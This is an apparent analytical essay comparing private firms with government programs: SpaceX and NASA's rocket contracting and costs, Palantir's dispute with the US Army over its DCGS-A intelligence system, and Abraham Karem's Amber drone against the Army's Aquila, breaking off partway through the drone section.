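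## SpaceX and NASA's own rockets, 2002–2026

Celera raced a public project that gave its results away. SpaceX competed with rockets that the US space agency, NASA, was developing, but NASA was also its most important customer. Elon Musk founded the company in 2002 with money he had made on the internet. He wanted people to settle Mars, and was surprised to learn that NASA was not close to sending anyone there. Rockets had been too expensive for small private groups since the German army overtook the amateurs in the 1930s. Companies such as Boeing built NASA's rockets, but NASA specified the designs and paid for the work.

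### Three failures and a cargo contract

SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, could lift only a small satellite. On its first launch, in March 2006, a fuel leak caught fire and the engine shut down after about half a minute. The second Falcon 1, launched a year later, reached space but not orbit because propellant sloshing in the upper stage made it unstable. On the third launch, in August 2008, the first stage ran into the second because it still had a little thrust left when they separated. SpaceX lengthened the pause before separation and tried again eight weeks later, on 28 September 2008, when Falcon 1 became the first privately developed liquid-fuel rocket to reach orbit.

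NASA was already paying SpaceX by then. The agency was about to retire the Space Shuttle and needed another way to supply the International Space Station. In 2006 its commercial cargo program offered SpaceX $278 million towards a much larger rocket, Falcon 9, and a capsule called Dragon. SpaceX had nearly run out of money by December 2008, when NASA ordered 12 cargo flights for $1.6 billion. Ansar and Flyvbjerg (2022) write in *How to Solve Big Problems*, a comparison of the two organisations, that SpaceX owes its existence to NASA's contracts.

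Falcon 9 first flew in June 2010. Dragon delivered its first cargo to the International Space Station in 2012. It carried its first astronauts there in 2020, ending nine years in which the United States could not launch its own crews.

### Fixed prices and cost-plus contracts

NASA had traditionally bought rockets under *cost-plus* contracts, which reimburse the contractor's costs and add a fee, so the government pays for the extra time if work runs late. A *fixed-price* contract sets the payment in advance, so the contractor keeps any savings and bears any overrun. In the cargo program, NASA paid the fixed price in installments, each due only after the company completed a milestone such as a design review or a test flight.

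Milestone payments also limited NASA's losses when a company failed. In 2006 the agency had chosen a second firm, Rocketplane Kistler, which could not raise the private money its agreement required. NASA ended the agreement in 2007 after paying about $32 million, and used the rest of the firm's award to bring in another company, Orbital Sciences.

Fixed prices did not work this well for every company. In 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts with Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts, worth up to $4.2 billion and $2.6 billion respectively. Boeing's Starliner capsule had such serious thruster problems on its first crewed flight that NASA brought the two astronauts home on SpaceX's Dragon. Boeing lost $2 billion because its costs exceeded its fixed prices, according to The Space Review's *Reassessing NASA procurement strategy*. One of two companies developing spacesuits for the Moon pulled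 out when its costs exceeded the contract price. NASA also paid for six small robotic Moon landers, at an average of less than $130 million each. One succeeded, two partially failed, one failed completely and two were cancelled.

NASA has switched a fixed-price contract back to cost-plus. In 2021 it agreed to pay Northrop Grumman $1.3 billion for the living quarters of a planned station in lunar orbit. Three years later it dropped the fixed price, saying it was difficult to run a development project that way. By April 2026, when NASA stopped the work, the contract had grown to $1.9 billion and a subcontractor had found corrosion throughout the module.

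A fixed-price contract motivates a company to save money, but the company must also know how, so these contracts work best when someone has already built something similar. Falcon 9 was new, but it used the same kind of engine as Falcon 1, and SpaceX had already learned from its failures, partly at its own expense.

### How SpaceX cut its costs

SpaceX makes most of its rockets' parts itself. It told NASA that every dollar of work it outsourced actually cost $3 to $5, because of subcontractors' overheads and profits.

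It also used many copies of one engine design. Falcon 9 has nine Merlin engines on its first stage and a tenth, adapted for vacuum, on its second. Each launch therefore gave the company practice at building and firing ten engines, compared with two for a rocket with one large engine per stage. Ansar and Flyvbjerg report that SpaceX built its first Merlin within three years, whereas a new rocket engine had usually taken at least seven. They report that it then kept improving the design.

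SpaceX was willing to test until something broke, and it found cheap ways to do so. Other companies dropped their used first stages into the sea. SpaceX began trying to land its own after each had finished the paying customer's job, so a crash cost little. Several crashed, but one landed safely in December 2015, and in March 2017 SpaceX relaunched a used first stage. The Wright brothers had learned from gliders in much the same way, while Langley's machine, like NASA's largest rockets, was too expensive to crash often.

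Landing a rocket saves money only if it flies many times. Suppose the first stage accounts for $60 million of a $100 million launch, recovering and refurbishing it costs $10 million a flight, and it lasts ten flights:

cost per launch = 60 ÷ 10 + 40 + 10 = $56 million

Keeping some fuel for landing might reduce the rocket's maximum load by 30 per cent. The cost per kilogram then falls by only 20 per cent with a full load, though a customer with a lighter satellite gets the whole 44 per cent saving. If the stage flies only once or twice, reuse costs more per kilogram than throwing the stage away.

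NASA had tried reuse first with the Space Shuttle, which flew 135 times in thirty years. Ansar and Flyvbjerg put the program's cost at $221 billion in 2012 dollars, or about $1.6 billion a flight. SpaceX found enough work for its rockets partly by launching satellites for Starlink, its own internet service, which it began doing in 2019. A launch log in Spaceflight Now's *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin’s moon landers* (2026) records the fiftieth Starlink mission of 2026 on 30 May.

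### What Falcon 9 would have cost NASA

NASA verified that SpaceX had spent about $390 million developing Falcon 9, including $90 million on Falcon 1. *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk* similarly gives just over $300 million for Falcon 9 alone. It puts the company's total spending at $800 million, which also covered Dragon, three launch sites, a factory and several flights. The $390 million may therefore leave out some of what SpaceX needed to build the rocket.

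People often compare this with a NASA estimate that the agency would have spent between $1.7 billion and $4.0 billion on the same rocket. Both numbers came from the NASA-Air Force Cost Model. New Space Economy's *How much would Falcon 9 have cost* explains that the model uses records of more than 130 past NASA and Air Force projects, none of them commercial. Analysts enter the weight of each component and choose settings for how the builder manufactures, manages and tests the hardware. The model then estimates the cost from the cost of comparable past hardware.

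NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) explains the two figures. In late 2010, analysts ran the model with settings for NASA's usual methods and estimated that NASA would have spent $4.0 billion. They got the $1.7 billion estimate by running it again with settings for SpaceX's approach, though still under a cost-plus contract.

NASA staff then visited SpaceX, where they learned that Falcon 9 used more existing hardware than they had assumed and that they had put some weights in the wrong categories. They ran the model again:

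| Estimate | Assumed contract | Test rockets included | Cost in 2010 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, NASA's methods | cost-plus | 1 | $3,977 million |
| First, SpaceX's methods | cost-plus | 1 | $1,695 million |
| Revised | cost-plus | 2 | $1,383 million |
| Revised | fixed-price | 2 | $443 million |

(The items behind the second figure add up to $1,659 million, so someone probably swapped two digits.)

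The revised cost-plus estimate is about three and a half times what SpaceX spent, rather than the four to ten times that Ansar and Flyvbjerg give. Part of the gap between the two revised estimates exists because only the cost-plus figure includes the contractor's fee, program support and contingencies, which total $483 million. Without them, the cost-plus estimate would be $900 million, about twice the fixed-price one.

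That remaining factor of two depends on what the analysts assumed. For the fixed-price run, they assumed no government oversight, stable requirements, an efficient team and lean management. The model can estimate how much these conditions save, but not whether a fixed-price contract produces them. SpaceX's actual spending is stronger evidence, because the company built the rocket with a few hundred employees for a fraction of what NASA's analysts estimated from the agency's records.

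### Comparing 203 missions

Ansar and Flyvbjerg collected data on 181 missions that NASA managed between 1963 and 2019 and 22 by SpaceX between 2002 and 2021. They wanted to know whether an organisation does better by building on a repeatable design, as SpaceX did with Falcon 9, than by starting each large project afresh.

| | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with data on cost overruns | 118 | 16 |
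| Average cost overrun | 90.0% | 1.1% |
| Median cost overrun | 45.8% | 1.5% |
| Average time from go-ahead or contract to first successful launch | 82.3 months | 49.2 months |
| Average schedule overrun | 57.2% | 39.8% |

Ansar and Flyvbjerg measured cost overruns differently for NASA and SpaceX. For NASA, they compared the final cost with the agency's estimate when it decided to go ahead. SpaceX did not publish such estimates, so they compared what the customer eventually paid with SpaceX's winning bid. They call this a serious caveat and think it probably biases the results somewhat in SpaceX's favour. To test for this bias, they checked SpaceX's revenue and funding, and concluded that the company could not have charged a tenth of its costs and stayed solvent.

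Their check makes it unlikely that SpaceX was selling launches far below cost. Another problem with the comparison is that under a fixed-price contract the customer pays roughly the agreed amount however much the company spends, so an average overrun of 1.1 per cent is to be expected even if SpaceX often exceeded its own budgets. By the same measure Starliner would have only a small overrun, because Boeing absorbed most of the losses.

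The two organisations also produced different things. NASA's Mars Observer carried eight scientific instruments, took 17 years to plan and build, and cost more than $1.3 billion before controllers lost contact with it in 1993. Such a probe is one of a kind, so its designers can't know in advance what every instrument will cost. SpaceX mostly launches cargo that others have built, and its prices don't include the cost of building it. Ansar and Flyvbjerg regard the missions as similar because they all carry payloads into space, but comparing only launch vehicles would be fairer.

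Falcon Heavy is essentially three Falcon 9 first stages side by side with a single upper stage. At its lowest advertised price, $90 million, and its maximum load of about 64 tonnes, it costs about $1,400 per kilogram lifted into low orbit, a forty-fourth of the Shuttle's cost. No customer can get both that price and that load, because a rocket that saves fuel for landing can't lift its maximum load. But even if the true figure were several times higher, Falcon Heavy would still be far cheaper than the Shuttle.

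The evidence on speed is more mixed. SpaceX took about three-fifths as long as NASA on average, but all of its missions with schedule data were late, and the study found no significant difference in how far the two overran their schedules. Ansar and Flyvbjerg also date Falcon 1's first success to March 2006, but that launch failed. If their data contain the same mistake, they understate SpaceX's time on that project by two and a half years, but its average time by less than two months.

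### The Space Launch System and Starship

While NASA was buying flights from SpaceX, it was building a much larger rocket in the traditional way. A 2010 law required the agency to develop the Space Launch System (SLS), using the Shuttle's parts and contractors where it could. Congress wanted it ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022. Each launch discards four engines of a type that the Shuttle reused.

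The Space Review puts the cost of building each SLS at $2.5 billion, excluding the Orion crew capsule and ground systems. According to Columbia Gorge News, NASA's inspector general projected that SLS and Orion together would cost at least $4.2 billion a launch over the first four missions, excluding development. The program can produce about one rocket a year. In 2021 NASA moved Europa Clipper, a probe to one of Jupiter's moons, from SLS to a Falcon Heavy that cost about $178 million, even though the trip would take more than five years instead of about three.

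The planned upgrades went worse. According to NASA OIG's *NASA’s Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026), the combined value of four contracts, three for upgrades and one for living quarters in lunar orbit, rose from $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion before NASA stopped the work in early 2026. The contract for a new launch tower rose from $383 million to almost $1.6 billion. The contractor, Bechtel, had underestimated the job, and NASA had ordered the tower before settling the design of the upper stage that required it. Because the contract was cost-plus, NASA had to pay for both mistakes.

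Congress wanted more from SLS than cheap launches. New Space Economy reports that the White House proposed ending the program after its third flight, but Congress set aside $1.025 billion a year for it through fiscal 2029. NASA's current head, Jared Isaacman, who had earlier paid SpaceX for two private flights to orbit, promised in an October 2026 speech to stop creating programs "too big to fail, too costly to succeed". He blamed institutional inertia and misplaced priorities, and rejected compromises made to please suppliers (Cowing, *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, 2026). No legislature chose SpaceX's contractors, which probably helped the company as much as any engineering decision.

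SLS did, however, send four astronauts around the Moon in 2026, and NASA brought them home safely. SpaceX's rival rocket, Starship, has not yet carried anyone. It is 407 feet tall, with 33 engines on its first stage, and SpaceX intends to reuse all of it. *SpaceX launches Starship on another test flight* (Dunn, 2026) reports that the spacecraft survived its landing in the Indian Ocean in July 2026, after earlier ones had exploded at splashdown or broken up in the air.

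Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026. On its fifteenth test flight, in mid-November, it released 26 Starlink satellites and spent most of a day in space before the launch tower caught the returning spacecraft in its mechanical arms for the first time (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test*, 2026). The first stage came down in the Gulf of Mexico instead of returning to the tower, and EconoTimes' *Starship Flight 15 Catches Ship as Super Heavy Explodes Before Splashdown* (2026) calls the flight a mixed result for reuse. By then SpaceX had flown Starship four times in six months, compared with two flights of NASA's SLS in four years.

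NASA's Moon plans involve both rockets. The agency plans to launch astronauts on SLS and land them in a version of Starship or a lander from Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company. It once hoped to land in 2024 and now aims for 2028, after a docking test in Earth orbit. SpaceX's Moon schedules have slipped too. IFLScience's *Artemis III has already been pushed back to late 2027* cites leaked SpaceX documents that gave September 2028 as the earliest date for a Starship landing. SpaceX also has to show that it can transfer propellant between two Starships in space before NASA will approve the lander.

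### What SpaceX owed to NASA

NASA's largest contribution was timely funding. It eventually paid $396 million towards developing Falcon 9 and Dragon, and SpaceX and its investors put in somewhat more. The cargo contract was even more important, because it guaranteed the company years of work when Falcon 1 had reached orbit only once. The Pentagon had also helped by paying for Falcon 1's first two launches.

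SpaceX also borrowed designs. The Merlin sprays fuel and oxygen into its combustion chamber through a central post, a method used earlier in the engine that landed Apollo astronauts on the Moon. Tom Mueller, who led the Merlin's design, had worked at TRW, which built that engine. Dragon's heat shield is a version of a material that NASA invented for a space probe in the 1990s. The Pentagon had also backed the idea of landing a rocket upright, paying for a small test vehicle, the DC-X, that took off and landed that way in 1993.

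Staff also moved between the two organisations. Michael Griffin, who advised Musk before SpaceX existed, ran NASA when it started the cargo program. William Gerstenmaier, who led human spaceflight at NASA for many years, joined SpaceX in 2020.

Other companies had access to all of this too. Boeing had more money, more experience and a longer relationship with NASA, and Orbital Sciences completed the same cargo program without developing a reusable rocket. NASA didn't ask SpaceX to land its first stages, and the company developed the technique largely at its own expense. SpaceX probably needed NASA's money to survive, but that money doesn't explain why SpaceX pulled so far ahead of other companies with NASA contracts.

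### What the government now depends on

The United States gained cheap access to space by buying launches from SpaceX, without taking over the company or owning its rockets. In 2025 the US Space Force assigned SpaceX 28 of the 54 launches in its main program for military and intelligence satellites. The company also launches most of NASA's cargo and all the American crews bound for the space station.

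NASA's reliance on SpaceX gives the company's owner, Elon Musk, unusual influence. In June 2025, after President Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies, Musk announced that SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, then reversed himself within hours. The Space Review warns that SpaceX might also drop Dragon or the lunar Starship to concentrate on data centres in space. It estimates that SpaceX charges two to four times what it spends on a Falcon 9 launch, so the company keeps much of the saving from reuse.

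NASA has tried to keep a second supplier for most jobs, but the alternatives have often been unreliable. Besides the trouble with Starliner, Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded in 2026, and Spaceflight Now reports that NASA then wanted another launcher for the first of the company's Moon landers. In October, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026), the agency was still waiting to test the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers before choosing between them. However, Ex Terra's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA’s Moon Lander Programs* reports that the inspector general found fixed prices had effectively controlled the cost of the lander contracts.

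SpaceX stopped being a small private group years ago. It has more than 10,000 Starlink satellites in service, the largest constellation of any operator. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $14.6 billion and a profit of $4.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026). Its capital spending in those three months, including for its AI business, was nearly $20 billion, while NASA's annual budget is about $25 billion.

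## Palantir and the US Army's intelligence software, 2008–2019

NASA was paying SpaceX before the company had reached orbit. The US Army, by contrast, resisted adopting software from Palantir, a Palo Alto company, for most of a decade, while Army officers in Afghanistan were asking for it and the Marines were already using it.

The people behind the payment company PayPal started Palantir, and In-Q-Tel, a venture fund the CIA created to invest in intelligence technology, was an early backer. Palantir said in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (U.S. Court of Federal Claims, 2016) that it developed its main product, Gotham, between 2004 and 2009 with In-Q-Tel's investment and cooperation. Public money therefore helped Palantir early on, though it came from a different agency than the one building the rival system. Palantir was probably still a small private group when it first approached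 the Army in January 2009, but by December 2013 it was valued at $9 billion.

### What the Army was building

The Army's system was called the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A). According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the Army set up the program in May 2001 to merge nine sets of intelligence systems. DCGS-A was meant to collect informants' reports, images and intercepted signals, add weather and terrain data, and show the results to commanders at every level. Before that, the data sat in separate databases that often could not exchange it.

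An Army research directorate in Maryland was the system's lead integrator, according to *Distributed Common Ground System*, a 2013 report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office. Companies including Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Booz Allen Hamilton did much of the work, and GAO counted 67 contractors. The Army had spent $2.8 billion by September 2013. It expected the system to cost $10.2 billion over its lifetime, down from $11.2 billion the year before, partly because the Army was shrinking.

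Auditors estimated in 2013 that the Pentagon had spent about $35 million on Palantir for the Marines and some Army units. The Army had spent about 80 times as much on DCGS-A, but that money also paid for hardware, and DCGS-A had almost 25,000 users at more than 1,700 locations.

Early versions of DCGS-A did badly in tests. In a laboratory trial in 2011, an essential function failed every 3.8 hours on average, when the requirement was 160 hours. A brigade then tried the system in the field at Fort Stewart, Georgia, in May and June 2012. The software for combining reports was in a top-secret area behind barbed wire and guards, but most of the reports were only secret and were kept outside it, so analysts had to keep going back and forth. Failures or restarts interrupted them about every eight hours, and they often had to redo lost work. DOT&E rated the system not effective, not suitable and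 not able to survive a cyberattack.

The Army removed the top-secret part, and the Pentagon approved the rest for full deployment that December. The next release did better in a 2015 test at Fort Bliss, Texas, where soldiers found the relevant data in all ten practice scenarios and drew appropriate conclusions within hours. DOT&E rated this release effective, though users still rated its usability poor. Most of the complaints from Afghanistan concern the earlier versions.

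### Linking people, places and events

Gotham combined data from many databases in different formats. Suppose one database holds an informant's report about a bomb maker, another lists phone numbers, and a third records where bombs have exploded. In Gotham, the man, the phone and each explosion would be separate items that an analyst could link, search and put on a map together. An engineer who worked on DCGS-A told The New Republic that the main difference between the two systems was that Palantir's database was itemised and flexible, while the Army's was static and resembled something from the 1990s.

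In November 2011, after roadside bombs had killed four soldiers of one brigade in five days, an intelligence analyst in Kandahar emailed several software companies for help. A Palantir representative already in Afghanistan came to the base. The analyst's team had spent about a day and a half trying to make a map with the Army's own system, DCGS-A. In three hours, the analyst recalled, the representative produced ten times as much information, including the insurgents' pattern of movement across the district and four failed attacks with the same type of bomb.

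Palantir's own expert gave this demonstration, and the account of it comes from an anonymous analyst who was already unhappy with DCGS-A. He said Palantir's tool for drawing links was no better than others, but that its software could find data and connect it across the whole system.

### Requests from Afghanistan

DCGS-A had been the Army's official program for this work since 2005. Palantir was not in the Army's annual budget, so a unit that wanted it had to ask headquarters for special funds. The Army's intelligence directorate, G-2, oversaw DCGS-A and opposed these requests. In 2009, G-2 had cancelled a laboratory evaluation of Palantir the day before it was due to start.

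In 2010 Michael Flynn, the head of intelligence in Afghanistan, urgently requested a system much like Palantir's. In late November 2011 the 82nd Airborne Division asked for Palantir itself, at a price of $2.5 million. It reported that problems that took several days with existing tools took a few hours with Palantir. Part of its memo repeats Flynn's wording almost exactly, so the two requests are not fully independent evidence. The Army responded by sending more DCGS-A equipment and staff. The division got Palantir about three months later, after Duncan Hunter, a congressman and former Marine, appealed to the Army's chief of staff, General Raymond Odierno.

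In February 2012 Odierno ordered the Army's testing command to assess Palantir. Its testers interviewed soldiers and, in a 50-page report dated 25 April, recommended installing more Palantir servers in Afghanistan and creating formal training courses. The Washington Times (2012) found that a version dated a month later left out both recommendations. The later version also omitted a paragraph about searching several databases at once, and moved a supervisor's complaint that DCGS-A was "overcomplicated" to the back pages. A memo then told everyone who had the first report to destroy it.

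The Army told TheBlaze (2014) that it had replaced the report to reflect Palantir's strengths and weaknesses properly. An internal investigation by Lieutenant General William Grisoli found no undue influence. But according to The Washington Times, his findings show that a G-2 official complained about the server recommendation on 12 May. The next day an officer at the testing command wrote that he was withdrawing the report and would send her the new draft. The emails show that the testers removed a recommendation in favour of DCGS-A's competitor after the office responsible for DCGS-A objected to it, but they do not prove that anyone tried to deceive the Army's leaders.

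Both versions relied on interviews, so neither was a proper comparison of the two systems. DOT&E tried to arrange one in 2013 but could not agree with the Army on what to test. In March 2014, *Foreign Policy* reported that an internal Pentagon study had found that a fairly cheap program could do many of DCGS-A's jobs (reposted in Small Wars Journal's *Wed Twofer*, 2014). The Pentagon had withheld the study for eight months.

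### The Army's defence

The Army argued that the two systems did different jobs. Lieutenant General Mary Legere, who ran G-2, said units used Palantir only to display data and show links, while DCGS-A gave analysts every layer of intelligence. At a press conference in December 2012, reported by The Washington Times, generals said that other systems could not fully use a brigade's data once it had moved to Palantir, and that the Army had granted nine of 13 requests for Palantir. An aide to Hunter replied that some commanders had waited months for approval or had gone to other agencies.

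Some officers were satisfied with DCGS-A. Colonel Dave Pendall, who had used it as a division's intelligence officer in eastern Afghanistan, said it met his requirements. It also made sense for the Army to want one system that worked from battalions up to headquarters, but that was a weak reason to refuse one division an extra tool for $2.5 million during heavy fighting. The Army may also have caused part of the compatibility problem. A neutral participant in a November 2011 meeting told The New Republic that the meeting had revealed that the Army had refused to give Palantir some of the codes it needed to connect to government systems.

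### The legal duty to consider commercial products

In 2014 the Army decided to end the first stage of DCGS-A early and build a new one around a modern data platform. Palantir argued that the Army could simply buy the platform. A law was on its side. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 requires agencies to buy commercial products "to the maximum extent practicable". Before asking for bids, an agency must research the market and determine whether a commercial product:

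- meets its requirements,
- could meet them if someone modified the product, or
- could meet them if the agency changed its requirements to a reasonable extent.

The Army did a good deal of research, most of which favoured buying at least part of the system. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018) describes four documents:

| Date | Document | Finding |
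|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | market study by MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation | start with commercial cloud services and a commercial data platform, then add other applications |
| December 2014 | Army analysis of companies' replies | Palantir could manage data and workflow, and could partly combine reports and support cyber intelligence |
| July 2015 | Army comparison of the options | commercial software with custom additions was the best choice |
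| 13 July 2015 | Army market research report | the Army could not buy the system as a commercial product |

The last report listed three features as not commercially available, including software for combining reports, but gave no evidence. It recommended a five-year development effort with two releases. In December 2015 the Army asked companies to bid on a contract to design, build and integrate the whole system, with their costs reimbursed.

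Palantir first complained to GAO, which also rules on disputes over federal contracts. The Army argued that it needed one company responsible for making all the parts work together. If the government chose the platform itself and another company could not integrate it, the Army said, the government would bear the risk. GAO accepted this argument and rejected the complaint in *Palantir USG, Inc* (2016). It noted that DCGS-A already contained about a hundred commercial products, and that Palantir did not claim to meet every requirement.

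Palantir sued on 30 June 2016. The next day, more than six months after asking for bids, the Army issued a formal finding that no commercial product would meet its needs. On 3 November Judge Marian Blank Horn ruled for Palantir and barred the Army from awarding the contract until it had complied with the 1994 law. The government appealed, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld her decision on 7 September 2018.

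GAO and the courts reached opposite results mainly because they gave different weight to what the Army had failed to consider. GAO accepted that no single product could do everything. The courts found that the Army had never properly considered modifying a product such as Gotham or adjusting its requirements to fit one. The appeals judges said they normally defer to an agency's choice of what to buy, but that the Army had dismissed commercial products with almost no explanation.

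### The contract and the reasons for the delay

The courts did not order the Army to buy Palantir's software. Federal News Network reported that by the time of the appeal ruling, the Army had replaced its plan for one large development contract with a series of smaller upgrades called "capability drops". The Army did this partly because of Judge Horn's order and partly to comply with a defence law that Congress had passed for 2017.

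For the first upgrade, soldiers tried competing products from Palantir and the defence contractor Raytheon between August and November 2018. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* review for 2019 found the first round's data inadequate for comparing the two, but judged the evidence from all the events together good enough to support a choice. Users found the new software useful and easy to use. The Army chose Palantir, and MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley’s data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence* reports that the award could be worth more than $800 million. The upgrade replaced the old system only in battalions. Brigades and higher headquarters kept theirs, so the Army was partly right that DCGS-A did more than Palantir.

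The simplest explanation for Palantir's success is that it had a better product for the work analysts did most. The Marines' choice of Palantir is good evidence for this, because they had compared it with DCGS-A and talked to soldiers who disliked DCGS-A. By 2015 Palantir reported more than 15,000 accounts in Marine intelligence at peak use. The 2018 competition, by contrast, compared Palantir with Raytheon's product rather than with DCGS-A.

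Palantir and the Army also developed software differently. Palantir sent staff to work near users, and its fixed-price contract with the Marines included regular updates. The Army tended to specify everything in advance. A veteran Pentagon analyst told The New Republic that the Army's developers treated every officer's request as a requirement and all requirements as equally important. The Army's first request for information in 2014 asked companies about their experience managing similar projects rather than about products they already sold. These habits probably explain much of the difference in quality, as well as why the Army kept trying to build a platform it could buy.

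Palantir also benefited from lobbying Congress. In 2011, three senators wrote to the military's Central Command about the Army's failure to use commercial tools. The Army's contractors lobbied as well, describing Palantir's product in their talking points as a small subset of DCGS-A. Political pressure got Palantir's software to the 82nd Airborne sooner, but it does not explain why the division wanted it.

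Palantir's better software was therefore not enough to bring it into general use in the Army. Officers had been asking for such software since 2010, and the law had favoured commercial products since 1994, but the units that wanted Palantir did not control the budget, and nobody had made the Army follow the law. Without the lawsuit, the Army would probably have paid another company to spend six years developing an Army platform. An ordinary start-up might have given up or run out of money by then, but Palantir could afford to wait and sue because it had other customers, many of them in the same government.

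Palantir has since become the established supplier. It was also the contractor for the Army's second upgrade. DOT&E reported in 2023 that the Army had so far operationally tested only the upgrade's cybersecurity. In May 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Palantir was again accusing a military agency, this time the Defense Intelligence Agency, of breaking the law by refusing to consider commercial software. Palantir had listed that agency as a satisfied customer in its dispute with the Army.

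## Drones from a garage workshop and from Ukrainian volunteers, 1977–2026

In the 1980s, the engineer Abraham Karem built a far more reliable drone than the US Army's. He didn't have enough money to wait for the Army and then sue it, as Palantir did, and he lost his company before the government found a use for his design. Ukrainian volunteers began adapting hobby drones for war in 2014, and within a decade their government was ordering such drones by the million.

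### A garage in Los Angeles

Karem was born in Baghdad and grew up in Israel, where he worked on fighter aircraft and then on a decoy drone. In 1974 he left the state-owned Israel Aircraft Industries to start his own drone company. He spent three years offering designs to the Israeli military without making a sale, and moved to the United States in 1977.

Smithsonian magazine's *The Man Who Invented the Predator* describes Karem's workshop as a 600-square-foot garage attached to his house in suburban Los Angeles. His two colleagues were Jack Hertenstein, an electrical engineer who flew radio-controlled models, and Jim Machin, a pre-med student Karem had met at a model-aircraft contest. By 1981 they had built Albatross, a 200-pound drone with a television camera in its nose. They made it from plywood and home-made fibreglass and used the kind of engine found in go-karts, according to The Jewish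 Standard's *Father of the Drones* (2012), which reposts a profile from *The Economist*.

That profile also credits Albatross with a 56-hour test flight, and Karem told Air Force Magazine much the same. But according to Smithsonian magazine, 56 hours was how long DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, calculated the drone could stay up. The best-documented long flight is a 38-hour one in June 1988 by Amber, Albatross's larger successor.

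### Aquila's record

The Army's Aquila drone, meant to show commanders what lay beyond the next hill, entered full development at Lockheed in 1979. The Army first planned to spend $563 million on the program, including the purchase of 780 aircraft, according to the GAO testimony to Congress *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Rodrigues, 1997). By 1987 it had spent more than $1 billion and expected to pay another $1.1 billion for only 376 aircraft. The program's planned cost per aircraft had risen from about $0.7 million to more than $5 million.

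In its last big test, at Fort Hood, Texas, in early 1987, Aquila met all its mission requirements on 7 of 105 flights. GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1987) reports that only 36 flights took off within an hour of the order, and that operators found just 15 per cent of the groups of vehicles they were looking for. Test officials compared the search to looking through a soda straw. The Army's separate targets for launch, flight and the other stages, taken together, required success on only about a quarter of missions.

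An earlier audit, GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1986), counted 10 crashes or unplanned parachute landings in 66 flights in 1984, 3 in 97 flights in the first five months of 1985, and 8 in 92 flights over the rest of that year. Aquila would not have carried parachutes in combat, so each of these failures would probably have destroyed an aircraft. It could fly for three hours at most, so the 255 flights totaled no more than 765 hours, and the Army had at least one failure for every 36 hours in the air.

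| | Aquila | Amber |
|---|---|---|
| Spending before cancellation | more than $1 billion | about $40 million from DARPA |
| Price per aircraft | $1.8 million, half of it for the camera system | $350,000 |
| Longest flight | 3 hours (design limit) | 38 hours |
| Crashes and forced landings | at least one per 36 hours | none or one in 650 hours |

The $40 million figure comes from Weapons and Warfare's *Gnat 750*, an anonymous account and the weakest source here. Amber's price comes from Karem and may not cover the same equipment as Aquila's. Bob Williams, the DARPA official who started the Amber project, told Smithsonian magazine that the drone flew 650 hours without a loss, but *The Economist* reported one accident. Even with one accident, Amber's safety record was about 18 times better than Aquila's.

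The difference in staff is harder to measure. Karem said an early version of Aquila needed 30 people to launch and that his team of three could do the job better. But by the time his company built Amber, it had grown to about 120 people and occupied 200,000 square feet of industrial space.

### Why Karem's drones stayed in the air

Karem chose endurance as his goal, which led to a light aircraft with long, thin wings. The power needed to keep an aircraft flying level is roughly:

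power = weight × speed ÷ (lift ÷ drag)

An aircraft's lift-to-drag ratio is the number of pounds its wings hold up for each pound of air resistance. A 200-pound aircraft flying at 60 miles an hour needs about 3.2 horsepower if this ratio is 10, but only 1.6 if it is 20. Long wings raise the ratio, so the aircraft burns less fuel each hour. Karem knew such designs well from contests to keep unpowered model aircraft up the longest.

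Aquila's designers had to satisfy many more requirements. The aircraft had to be light enough for four soldiers to carry, and it had to land in a net because front-line units had no runway. It also had to find targets, mark them with a laser for guided shells, and survive Soviet air defences. To help it survive, designers used a radio link that resisted jamming but degraded the video operators needed to find targets. In 1983 the Army decided to launch Aquila from the rear, where there was more room, yet it kept the weight limit and the net. Rodrigues told Congress that drones become harder to build as they are given more to do.

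Karem put reliability ahead of extra features. He thought pilots' mistakes had caused many earlier crashes, so he and Hertenstein practised on cheap trainers first, as the Wright brothers had with gliders. Each trainer cost $10,000, compared with $300,000 for the Albatross prototype. They built ten, expecting to crash them all, but crashed only one. Karem also refused to fit parachutes because he wanted his engineers to concentrate on preventing crashes.

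The comparison is still somewhat unfair to Aquila. Amber never had to guide artillery shells from a muddy field near the front, and its own developers flew it, whereas soldiers operated Aquila at Fort Hood. But the Army had chosen Aquila's requirements. In 1984 it compared Aquila with seven other drones, some of which could fly for nine hours, and concluded that adapting one would cost more and take longer. GAO found that the study had left out production costs, which were lower for the other drones.

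### How the government dropped Amber and bought the Predator

Karem's lead in demonstrating drones depended on public money almost from the start. DARPA paid for Albatross's flight tests after a consultant told its director that Karem was a "national asset". It then hired Karem's company, Leading Systems, to build Amber. *Leading Systems Amber* dates the contract to 1984 and the first flight to November 1986. The Navy, which wanted drones to direct its ships' guns, paid much of the cost.

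Government projects had also flown capable drones. The Air Force flew more than 3,400 drone missions in the Vietnam War era, using jets that a secret reconnaissance agency had spent more than $1 billion developing, according to the Mitchell Institute's history *Air Force UAVs*. Boeing's Condor, which began as a DARPA project, flew for 60 hours and reached 67,000 feet, but only one was built. Karem was the first to make long flights reliable at a price that let the military afford many aircraft, although others had already built useful drones and one that could fly for days.

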